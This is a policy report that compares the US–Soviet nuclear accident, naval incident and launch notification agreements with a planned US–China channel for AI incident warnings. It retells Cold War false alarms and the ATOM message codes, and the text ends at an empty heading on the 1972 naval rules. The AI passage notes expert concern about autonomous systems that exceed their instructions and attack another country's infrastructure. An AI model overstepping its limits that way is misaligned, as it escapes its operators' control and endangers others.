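# US–Soviet accident notification agreements as models for AI incident warnings

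## The three US–Soviet agreements and the problem they addressed

Between 1971 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union signed three agreements under which each promised to tell the other about events that might look like the start of a war. None of the agreements eliminated any weapons. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 covers nuclear accidents and unexplained signals on missile warning systems. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 sets rules for warships and military aircraft that meet on or over the high seas, and requires notice of dangerous activities there. The Launch Notification Agreement of 1988 requires each side to announce every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine.

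Policy analysts are citing these agreements because Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the Cold War's warning arrangements are a better guide to this channel than arms control is, because the channel would not restrain either country's AI and has no enforcement or verification.

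### How an accident could pass for an attack

The danger came from the speed of missiles. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, compared with hours for a bomber, and it can't be recalled as a bomber could. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of missile launch notices, lists this loss of decision time, along with the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, among the pressures that moved the two governments toward practical steps. Detecting a launch, checking it and reaching the president use up much of the half hour. Robert Gates, a former CIA director and defense secretary, put the time left to order retaliation at three to seven minutes, in a memoir passage reproduced in Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012). A leader who waited longer risked losing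 missiles and command posts on the ground. The two governments therefore needed to resolve a false signal faster than an embassy could deliver a letter.

Machines could produce the false signal by themselves. On 9 November 1979, a false attack warning entered the computers of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missiles. The system automatically passed it on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to an official memorandum to the president held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The displays showed a full-scale Soviet strike aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015) stresses in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators could not mistake the pattern for anything smaller. The apparent cause, according to the National Security Archive, was routine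 testing of an overworked computer system.

More false warnings followed in June 1980. Within two minutes Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, had alerted its crews and told them to start their engines. An official report held by the National Security Archive calls this a precaution that crews often practised, and adds that "nothing irreversible was done." A Soviet observer who noticed the bombers but didn't know about the computer fault would have found it harder to reach that conclusion. If the Soviets had responded with their own alert, the Americans would have had a real signal as well as the false one. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that the defense secretary told President Carter to be ready for another false alert, but expressed confidence that human safeguards would prevent a crisis.

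A test launch posed a different problem, because the missile was real and only its purpose was in doubt. Early in a flight, a warning system can project only the area where the missile might land, which operators call a fan. On 14 March 1980, American sensors picked up two Soviet missiles launched from the Kuril Islands. Such launches were not unusual, but the fan of one missile covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection, officers convened a threat assessment conference at 21:32, and the aircraft that served as the emergency airborne command post began to roll. The conference ended five minutes later, after the sensors had placed both impacts in Kamchatka, on Soviet soil. The procedures worked, but they took about as long as Gates estimated a president would have to make the decision.

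An accident with a weapon could cause the same confusion even with no missile in the air. If a warhead exploded at a base or on a ship, the first reports would show only that there had been a nuclear explosion. The weapon's owner might soon learn the cause, but its rival would see the explosion and then the owner's forces going on alert. The risk continued after the Cold War. In 1995, as Alberque and colleagues recall, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an attack by American submarine missiles. Norway was not a party to any of the three agreements.

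### What the two governments signed

The 1971 agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where the two governments negotiated limits on their nuclear forces. According to the history that accompanies the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, early discussions alongside the main talks showed that both delegations worried about accidental war. They created one working group on the information each side should give the other after a nuclear incident, and another on improving the Direct Communications Link, the Washington–Moscow hotline set up in 1963. The groups had settled the main points by the summer of 1971, and the governments signed an agreement on each subject on 30 September, about eight months before the first SALT accords on weapons.

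Soviet negotiators asked for safeguards against unauthorised launches, common action against attacks by third countries, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, as Alberque and colleagues report. The Americans proposed that each side notify the other of accidental or unexplained nuclear incidents, interference with warning and command systems, and missile launches toward the other country. The Accidents Measures Agreement follows the American list closely. The Soviet requests appear only as a general pledge to guard against accidental or unauthorised use. Notification was the part both sides could accept while they continued the harder bargaining over forces.

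The 1972 agreement came out of naval talks that the United States proposed in March 1968, after a run of collisions and mock attacks at sea, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The 1988 agreement filled gaps in the earlier two. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, the 1971 duty covered only launches toward the other party, and the warnings to ships and aircraft under the 1972 agreement did not have to identify the hazard as a missile. The two Soviet missiles that came down in Kamchatka in March 1980 illustrate the first gap. The 1971 agreement did not require notice of a flight that stayed within Soviet territory, no matter how its early track looked from Colorado.

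| Agreement and date | Trigger | Timing | Channel | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 30 September 1971 | An unexplained, accidental or unauthorised incident with a possible nuclear detonation; unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or signs of interference with them; in each case if war could result | Immediately | Direct Communications Link for urgent messages | Consultations when both sides agree to hold them |
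| The same agreement, for planned launches | A missile launch beyond national territory toward the other party | In advance, with no minimum period | Any channel, depending on urgency | As above |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 25 May 1972 | Planned actions that endanger ships or aircraft; incidents between the two sides' forces | Three to five days ahead, as a rule, for planned actions | Public notices to airmen and mariners; naval attachés for incidents | A meeting every year |
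| Launch Notification Agreement, 31 May 1988 | Any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours ahead | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the notification offices in Washington and Moscow | Consultations when both sides agree to hold them |

A *trigger* is the event that obliges a party to send a notice, and some triggers in the table are much harder to act on than others. A party sends an *advance notice* before a planned event that the other side could misread. This is relatively easy, because the sender has chosen the event, knows the date and has time to prepare the notice. A party sends an *emergency warning* immediately after something unplanned. It must first discover that something has gone wrong, then judge that it is serious enough to report, and then admit it to a rival before it has all the facts. The 1988 agreement covers only advance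 notices. The 1971 agreement covers both, and leaves the sender to decide whether an incident "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war."

None of the three agreements provides for inspectors. Each side relied on its *national technical means*, meaning its own satellites, radars and other sensors, to monitor the other. This monitoring gave the launch notices much of their value, because a government that fired without an announcement, or fired at a different part of the ocean from the one it had announced, could expect the other side to see it. Sensors were far less useful for detecting an accident that stayed inside a bunker or a computer room.

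Agreements of this type are *confidence-building measures*, steps rivals take to make their actions easier to interpret without limiting the weapons or technology they hold. The term came into formal use only in 1975, at the Helsinki conference on European security, according to *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report uses the scholar Marie-France Desjardins's list of four such measures: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, rules of the road for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. The 1971 and 1988 agreements almost entirely concern sharing information, while the 1972 agreement adds rules of the road. Definitions differ on whether confidence-building measures must be voluntary and non-binding. Lonergan describes them that way, which fits the 2026 plans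 for AI better than the Cold War texts. The 1988 agreement, for example, states that each party "shall provide" its notices, and it required a party that wished to leave to give twelve months' warning in writing.

### Warning a rival and teaching a rival

A message about an accident can stop a rival from misreading what happened, and it can also teach the rival how to avoid the same accident. Discussions of AI often conflate these two purposes.

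In November 1979, a routine test put a false missile attack on the live displays of the American warning system. To keep Moscow from misreading the American alert, Washington would have needed to send only a sentence or two saying that a computer had raised a false alarm and no attack was under way. A message like this has to arrive within minutes, and the sender can write it before anyone knows the cause. To help Soviet engineers avoid the same fault, Washington would have had to explain how the test reached the live displays. That explanation requires an investigation, is more useful to engineers than to duty officers, and describes the warning system's weak points to the country best placed to exploit them.

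The three agreements served mainly the first purpose. Article 5 of the 1971 agreement commits each party, in unexplained nuclear incidents, to act in a way that reduces the chance of "its actions being misinterpreted." A notice under the 1988 agreement gives a date, a launch area and an impact area, but does not describe how the missile works or what a failed test revealed. The only clause in the 1971 text on preventing accidents at their source requires each side to maintain and improve its own safeguards "as it deems necessary," but not to describe them. The yearly naval meetings under the 1972 agreement came closest to joint learning, because officers reviewed past incidents and could propose better rules. Even so, the meetings concerned waters the two navies shared, and neither navy was showing the other how to build a safer ship.

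This division suited both governments. CNAS describes their shared aim as ensuring that any nuclear war would result from a deliberate decision, not a misunderstanding. A state can want that and still hope its rival's weapons work badly. Safety lessons are harder to share because fixing an unreliable system may also make it more effective. But they are less urgent, and much of what is worth sharing can be published openly, without a hotline. CNAS accordingly lists sharing civilian research on AI safety as a separate measure to reduce the risk of accidents.

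The purposes overlap somewhat. A government told that an event was an accident will want to know what kind of accident, and in a crisis it may not believe a rival without some account of the cause. But requiring a full technical explanation before a warning can go out will make warnings late, and if an agreement collects only quick warnings, nobody will learn much from them.

The US–China talks already include both purposes. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a channel for rapid warnings of serious AI incidents, which would help prevent misreading. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that the same dialogue is also to cover how to assess advanced models before their release and how to keep humans in charge of them. The Cold War agreements offer much less help with these questions of safety practice.

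### Frontier models and AI incidents

An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that people write. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier one year may not count the next. Private companies build most frontier models, and the same model may write software for a bank and sort intelligence for an army.

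An *AI incident*, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. People disagree about what should count, and the US and Chinese announcements of September 2026 do not settle the question. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a sentence from each. Beijing's refers to "AI incidents" and Washington's to "SI incidents," using the Trump administration's new name for AI, super intelligence, but neither sentence defines "incidents."

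Several different events could fall under it. The clearest example is a malfunction. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation on AI* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, relays a CNN report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. In spring 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was getting ready when a closer review exposed the mistake. The case is more like the NORAD alarms than a runaway weapon, because a machine produced false evidence of a hostile act and people began to respond to it.

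The theft of a frontier model might also call for a warning. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can run it without the developer's safeguards. A government might want to warn a rival that criminals had stolen a model, but would be unlikely to do so if it suspected the rival of the theft.

Cyberattacks most resemble the old nuclear problem. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports the concerns of two participants in a long-running US–China expert dialogue. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution considers an autonomous system that attacks the other country's nuclear command network or vital infrastructure. The system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or been taken over by someone else, and the country under attack might struggle to distinguish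 any of these from an attack that was ordered. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, the other country could mistake the response for an attack, and retaliation could begin before anyone had understood the first event. Jiang proposes a military hotline over which a government could declare that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Article 2 of the 1971 agreement has almost the same list for nuclear weapons, referring to an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident."

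## The 1971 duty to warn of nuclear accidents and false alarms

The Accidents Measures Agreement has nine short articles. Articles 2, 3 and 4 require notices, Article 5 mostly permits them, and the others deal with safeguards, the channel for sending messages, consultation and the agreement's duration. In the text published by the U.S. Department of State, a party has to report an accident or a warning-system alarm only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war.

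### What each article requires

Article 1 leaves each side to judge its own safeguards, so neither government could use it to ask how the other guarded its warheads or tested its computers.

Article 2 requires immediate notice of a possible nuclear detonation. It also requires the party that owns the weapon to try to make it harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. Only the second duty depends on ownership, so on a plain reading, a government that saw an explosion and didn't know whose weapon had caused it would still have to send a notice.

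In 1985 the two governments recorded a common understanding that the agreement also applied to nuclear incidents caused by third parties, such as terrorists. If a stolen bomb exploded in Moscow, Soviet leaders might blame Washington before anyone had traced the device, and the understanding gave both sides a reason to talk first. It fell well short of the common action against third countries that Soviet negotiators had asked for before 1971.

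Under Article 3, which covers unidentified objects and interference with warning systems, the country that feels threatened must notify the country it suspects. This gives the suspected country a chance to explain the object, but the notifying country has to reveal what its sensors have detected, or what it believes they have detected.

Article 4 requires notice of planned launches toward the other party, whether or not they risk war. In 1987 a protocol between the two governments moved these notices to the new Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

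Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each party must act to avoid being misread, and may send or request information when it thinks the danger of war warrants this. The article creates no duty to answer a request. The remaining articles cover the hotline and consultations, and put the agreement into force on signature for an unlimited time.

### Who decides that war is possible

An accident on the Kamchatka peninsula in September 1977 shows how much the duty to warn depended on whether an incident was judged to involve a possible detonation and a risk of war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how a crew loading a nuclear-armed missile onto a submarine damaged its fuel tanks. The missile caught fire and exploded, and its warhead landed undamaged in the water, where the Soviets recovered it. An officer at the scene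 who knew the warhead was intact could reasonably have concluded that there was no possible detonation or risk of war, and so no duty to report. An American analyst who learned only of an explosion at a nuclear submarine base would have had much more reason to worry.

The risk that Article 2 refers to depends partly on what the other side sees and how it interprets what it sees. The sender has to judge that risk, even though it usually knows less about its rival's fears than about the accident itself. Article 5 explicitly leaves the decision to each party with the words "in its view." Articles 2 and 3 do not specify who decides, but the agreement set up no panel or inspectorate that could overrule a government that stayed silent.

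There was a good case for some reporting threshold. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (March 1978) told President Carter that the American warning system had produced seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976. In all seven cases, the commander of NORAD had rated his confidence that an attack was under way as "no". Soviet alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, according to accounts that Podvig cites. A duty to report every alarm would have given each side a running record of the weaknesses in the other's warning system, and the recipients might have stopped treating the notices as urgent.

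But the condition also weakens the requirement to warn "immediately." The danger is greatest in the first minutes of an alarm, when the sender knows least. By the time its officers have worked out what happened, they may be able to say that there was never a risk of war, and that the agreement therefore required nothing.

### The secret protocol of 1976

On 30 September 1976, the two governments signed a protocol in Geneva to speed up emergency warnings under the 1971 agreement. They worked through the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that handled questions about their arms agreements. The protocol created six hotline messages, each consisting of the word ATOM and a three-digit number. Both capitals held the full text for each number, so an operator could send a warning without drafting it. *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (Drennon, 1977), a Pentagon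 paper for the White House, includes a copy of the protocol.

| Message | Situation | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation that could lead to war | Send relevant information as it thinks necessary |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects, and war could result | Urgently send the information it has |
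| ATOM 333 | The sender has detected interference with its warning systems or their communications, and war could result | Urgently send the information it has |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch has sent a missile without a nuclear weapon beyond national territory, in a direction that the other side could misread | Send relevant information as it thinks necessary |
| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and wants clarification | Urgently send the information it has |
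| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the sender fears that the other side will misread its actions | Send relevant information as it thinks necessary |

The protocol filled two gaps in the 1971 text. Article 4 covered only planned launches, and ATOM 444 gave the parties a way to report a missile that had gone astray. Article 5 allowed a party to ask about an incident, and the protocol required the other party to reply. The protocol still left several decisions to the sender. For example, a government would send ATOM 444 only if it judged that the other side could misinterpret the flight and that a notice was warranted.

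None of the six messages fits a computer fault well. A country sending ATOM 222 would be reporting that it had detected objects, when it might have detected nothing. ATOM 666 comes closer, but it refers to an "unexplained nuclear incident," which is an odd way to describe a faulty chip.

The codes reduced the time needed for drafting, transmission and translation, but left in place the slow step of getting the president's approval. According to Drennon, every outgoing hotline message needed that approval, given directly or through one of three senior officials. Once the president had approved a message of two or three sentences during an emergency conference call, the Pentagon could get it to Moscow within five minutes. Translating an incoming official message had usually taken about ten minutes.

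### American false alarms in 1979 and 1980

The radar alarm of 3 October 1979 resembles the events Article 3 describes. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* records that the Air Force radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile. At four in the morning the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom later told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Drennon allowed about that long just to transmit a short message, so if the missile had been real, a query might have reached Moscow at about the time the warhead hit its target.

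The alarm of 9 November 1979, when test data reached NORAD's live displays, fits the article less well because the sensors had detected nothing. In a report forwarded to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the sequence of events. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and detected none. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions within a minute, and a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

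By then other parts of the military had responded. NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president, according to the National Security Archive. The officers on the threat assessment conference saw no need to convene the next level, the Missile Attack Conference, which included the president and the defense secretary, so the alarm never formally reached the people who could authorise a hotline message. In Robert Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

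American newspapers had the story by 11 November, and Soviet leaders probably learned of the alarm from them. The National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had already noticed. On 13 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance an oral message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to Carter. Its text, held by the Archive, begins with the statement that "reports have been received" of a false signal and an American alert. This wording suggests that Washington had not already sent a notice.

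Brezhnev called the alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it. He wanted such errors ruled out "not 99 but all 100 per cent." He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had told Carter or the defense secretary, because he took them to mean that the world could come to the brink without American leaders knowing. He did not mention the 1971 agreement in the message or accuse the United States of failing to give notice. His question about the mechanism was about American safeguards, which Article 1 leaves to the United States.

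National Security Archive documents show that NORAD staff had earlier recommended a separate computer for testing, and that the request had failed for lack of funds. After the false alarms of June 1980, the Pentagon listed a separate test computer among its corrective measures.

In the White House, Odom told Brzezinski in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* that Brezhnev's message was "not a serious communication" but the start of a propaganda campaign, and recommended a sharp reply. The Soviet news agency TASS had taken up the same theme as the message. NATO was due to decide in December whether to place new American missiles in Europe, and Odom feared that Moscow would use the false alarm to turn public opinion against them.

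Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed. In a memo held by the National Security Archive, he pointed out that false alerts were not rare and that Washington would also worry about a similar Soviet alert. He called the proposed reply "gratuitously snotty" and offered a draft that began by acknowledging that Soviet concern was understandable. The harsher version prevailed, partly because Vance approved it by accident and then did not want to reopen the matter.

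The United States replied on 4 December, more than three weeks after the alarm. A mid-level State Department official delivered the reply to a diplomat at the Soviet embassy. In it, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that its forces were under reliable control. The Soviets answered later that month that they had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern," not to start an argument.

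Other governments received better information than Moscow did, and sooner. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) shows that the Pentagon had given a Dutch attaché the gist of the incident by 14 November, because the Dutch defence ministry expected a question in parliament. The telegram, sent two weeks later, told American diplomats to brief the rest of NATO while Washington was still considering its reply to Moscow. It wrongly attributed the launch of the fighters to an earlier alert; the National Security Archive, citing the scholar Scott Sagan, notes that there was no earlier alert. When Brown suggested to Carter how to explain the incident, he listed Congress, the media and allies as the audiences, but not the Soviet Union.

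Washington could have argued that the 1971 agreement did not require it to notify Moscow. The sensors had detected no unidentified objects, a faulty test was not obviously interference, and the officers on duty had concluded within six minutes that there was no attack. These reasons would not have helped a Soviet officer who saw fighters and a command aircraft taking off and had no access to NORAD's screens.

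The false alarms of June 1980 are a clearer example. On 3 June a NORAD computer began putting 2s in place of zeros in its routine messages, which reported first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip, although Brown later told a surprised Carter that engineers could not make the chip fail again. The airborne command post of American forces in the Pacific took off after officers had already judged the warning false, and it stayed in the air for several hours. A notice sent half an hour late would still have been useful, because the Soviets could still have misread the flight.

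On 6 June the computers produced almost the same data again. White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews scrambled again, although officers resolved the alarm without a threat assessment conference. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and set off a chain reaction. One official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

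Once again, the Soviets raised the subject. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko brought up the alerts with the American ambassador in Moscow, and on 16 June Dobrynin asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about them. According to the National Security Archive, Muskie replied that human judgment kept false signals from creating any danger of war. He was probably right about the American side, but he gave this answer ten days after the second alarm, and only because Dobrynin had asked.

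### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

The Soviet warning system had recently made two errors of its own when Brezhnev demanded that errors be ruled out completely. Podvig recounts that in January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East, without telling his superiors, ran a combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff before the early-warning command called it off with about seven minutes left until the supposed impact. In March 1979 a computer treated an American missile track used for calibration as a real one. NORAD had a very similar error eight months later.

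The best-known false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983, during a very tense period in US–Soviet relations. A computer processing satellite data reported the launch of one American missile and, a few minutes later, several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite command centre, had his crew check the equipment and software. They found no fault, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov also thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. He reported the alarm as false. A commission later concluded that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

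Podvig thinks the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger. The computer's alarm had apparently reached the General Staff automatically, but there is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on it. Under Soviet procedure, leaders who believed a warning could first issue a preliminary command, which connected the communications needed for a launch order. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. On this account, acting on the false alarm would have brought the Soviet Union closer to a launch but would not have started one. Podvig relies largely on memoirs and interviews, since almost no Soviet documents on such accidents are available, but several features of the system he describes support his conclusion.

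There is no public evidence that Moscow told Washington about the 1983 alarm. The oldest source that Podvig cites for it is a 1993 article in a Russian military history journal, published after the Soviet Union had collapsed. No American reaction from 1983 is on record, as would be expected without a notice or a leak.

The Soviet alarm fitted Article 3 at least as well as the American ones. The satellite system had reported missiles that nobody could explain, at a time when each side expected the worst of the other. In an ATOM 222 message, Moscow would have asked Washington for urgent clarification. Washington could truthfully have replied that it had launched nothing, but an attacker would have sent the same reply. The answer could therefore have supported Petrov's judgment but not replaced it. Soviet officers had better evidence in the satellite picture and the small number of missiles.

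Petrov also judged the alarm false before the agreement could matter. The 1971 channel connected heads of government, while the officers who caught the errors of 1979 and 1983 worked several levels below them and took only minutes. A system that resolves false alarms at a low level is working well, but this does not naturally lead to a message to the other country's leader.

### Chernobyl, a new convention and the loss of K-219

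The 1971 agreement did not require notice of the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986, because the accident involved a reactor and not a weapon. Moscow made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power plant had detected radioactivity. The delay kept neighbouring countries from protecting their people in time and badly damaged the Soviet government's reputation.

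Governments responded within five months, adopting a new treaty in Vienna in September 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to notify the agency and the countries that an accident may physically affect "forthwith." The notice must give the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. The state must then promptly supply the information it has that could help others limit the effects of radiation.

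The duty applies when an accident at a reactor or similar facility releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for safety in another country. Applying this trigger still requires judgment, but other countries can measure the physical effect it concerns. Instruments like the Swedish ones could expose a government that hides a large release, whereas a government that hides a false alarm under the 1971 agreement has to worry mainly about leaked information.

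The convention is weaker on nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents that the main duty does not cover. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including China, declared that they intended to report weapons accidents too, but did not accept a duty to do so. The 1971 agreement therefore remained the only binding promise between the United States and the Soviet Union to report such accidents to each other, and it applied only if war could result.

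A test came about a week after governments adopted the convention. On 3 October 1986, fuel leaked into a missile tube on the Soviet submarine K-219, north of Bermuda, and exploded. The submarine carried 16 ballistic missiles and about 30 nuclear warheads. Three men died in the explosion and fire, and a fourth, Sergey Preminin, died after shutting down a reactor by hand. The submarine sank three days later, after a tow line broke.

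This time the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, sent President Reagan a message two hours before TASS reported the fire, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. He assured Reagan there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination. Reagan expressed regret at the deaths and offered help. Reagan (1986) noted the message in *Diary Entry* and added, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect."

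The sources disagree about how quickly the message came. The National Security Archive (2016) dates both the explosion and the notice to 3 October, in its introduction to the transcript of a Politburo meeting held on the day the submarine sank. Reagan recorded the call under 4 October, and the newspaper also placed the fire on that day. The warning may have arrived up to a day after the explosion. That would have been early enough to explain why Soviet ships were gathering around a damaged submarine, but too late if Washington had mistaken the explosion for the start of an attack.

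The Politburo discussion shows why the leadership was willing to be open. Gorbachev told his colleagues that Reagan had thanked the Soviets for informing him quickly, and proposed doing the same after the sinking, with messages to the Americans, the IAEA and TASS. Gromyko also wanted a statement for Soviet citizens. Some members worried that the Americans might raise parts of the wreck and study its design, but the head of the navy said the design was outdated. The National Security Archive attributes the new openness to embarrassment over Chernobyl and to the upcoming Reykjavik summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, and does not mention the 1971 agreement.

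Gorbachev's assurances also make it harder to count the message as an Article 2 notice. That article applies to incidents with a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war, and Gorbachev wrote that there was no such danger. By his own account, the agreement may not have required him to report the event. Such an assurance is often what the other side most needs to hear, but the 1971 text does not clearly require the sender to provide it.

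The Soviets continued to give such notice after the Reykjavik summit. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Gorbachev sent brief messages to President Bush and the prime ministers of Britain and Norway after the submarine Komsomolets caught fire and sank in the Norwegian Sea in April 1989. The Soviets also told the IAEA that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or contamination.

### What the missing notices can show

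The declassified records and histories of these events contain no message that either government identified as a notice under Article 2, 3 or 5. The K-219 message comes closest in substance, but nobody has shown that Soviet officials sent it because of the agreement or that they used the ATOM codes.

This silence is stronger evidence in some cases than in others. The evidence against an earlier notice is strong for November 1979, because historians have Brezhnev's complaint, records of the arguments in Washington over how to answer it, and summaries of the reply and the Soviet response. Brezhnev referred to reports, and the Americans discussed his message as the opening of the exchange. The evidence is a little weaker for June 1980, when Soviet officials had to ask about the alerts, which suggests that nobody had told them. The silence proves much less for September 1983, since Podvig describes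 the Soviet record as "fragmentary and incomplete."

Drennon wrote in 1977 that former presidents had chosen not to release information about their use of the hotline, except for the exchanges during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. The 1976 protocol, which contained six agreed warning messages, may have been entirely secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive. The two governments could therefore have sent one of these messages without the public learning of it.

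Even if the archive were complete and contained no notices, there would be two possible explanations. Perhaps no event ever met the condition, because officers settled every alarm before it could create a risk of war. Or perhaps some events did meet it, and the government concerned chose not to report them. The text of the agreement makes these hard to tell apart, because the same government judges the risk and decides whether to send a notice. The agreement may also have had effects that the messages wouldn't show. For instance, an officer who knew that Moscow had a code for reporting a stray missile might have waited a little longer before assuming it was an attack.

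Brezhnev's complaint is more informative than the missing notices because he did not invoke the 1971 agreement, which required immediate notice of certain warning-system alarms. He had just learned of an American false alarm, apparently from the press, and he wanted to put Washington in the wrong. He may have thought the condition about nuclear war gave the Americans an easy answer. He may also have seen that a broad reading of Article 3 would have obliged the Soviet Union to report its own false alarms, including the one from that March.

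## The 1972 rules on naval incidents and their yearly review

The 1971 agreement required each government to report its own accidents, which its rival often had not seen. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 covered encounters between ships and aircraft, where both crews were witnesses and a crew with a grievance had a strong incentive to report it. The two navies also agreed to meet each year to review incidents. These differences partly explain why there is clear evidence that both sides used the naval agreement, but not that they used the 1971 one.

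### Collisions and mock attacks

In the 1950s the US Navy had no serious rival on the oceans. Soviet strategists thought nuclear weapons had made sea power irrelevant, according to Air University's review of naval historian David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*. Most confrontations that decade were in the air, as American planes flew along, and sometimes across, the Soviet border to locate radars.

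After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov expanded the Soviet Navy from a coastal force into an oceangoing fleet. In a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Moss cites Winkler's view that this build-up and the American war in Vietnam brought the two navies into close contact. According to Pedrozo (2012), American crews faced low passes by aircraft, threatening manoeuvres, mock attacks from the sea and air, and "shouldering," in which one ship deliberately bumps another. The Federation of American Scientists says both navies made threatening movements.

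The worst political reaction followed minor collisions between American and Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days in 1967. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, reports that the collisions caused only dents and bent guardrails, and thinks they were probably accidents. Many Soviet captains were young and had little experience of handling ships at close quarters. But Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said that future orders to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Gorshkov responded by warning of what could follow if ships that collided also opened fire.

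The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, further collisions involving destroyers in April 1970 and October 1971 made the need obvious. The delegations met for nine days in Moscow in October 1971 and for another nine in Washington in May 1972. Smith credits the quick result to the naval staffs, who treated the talks as a practical discussion and kept them away from political attention.

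Politics probably helped too. The first round of talks took place in the same week that the two governments announced President Nixon's visit to Moscow, and the second ended days before he left. The leaders wanted agreements to sign, and they signed nearly a dozen. Gorshkov and the US secretary of the navy, John Warner, signed the naval agreement on 25 May 1972, but it drew less attention than the first limits on nuclear missiles.

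### What the rules required

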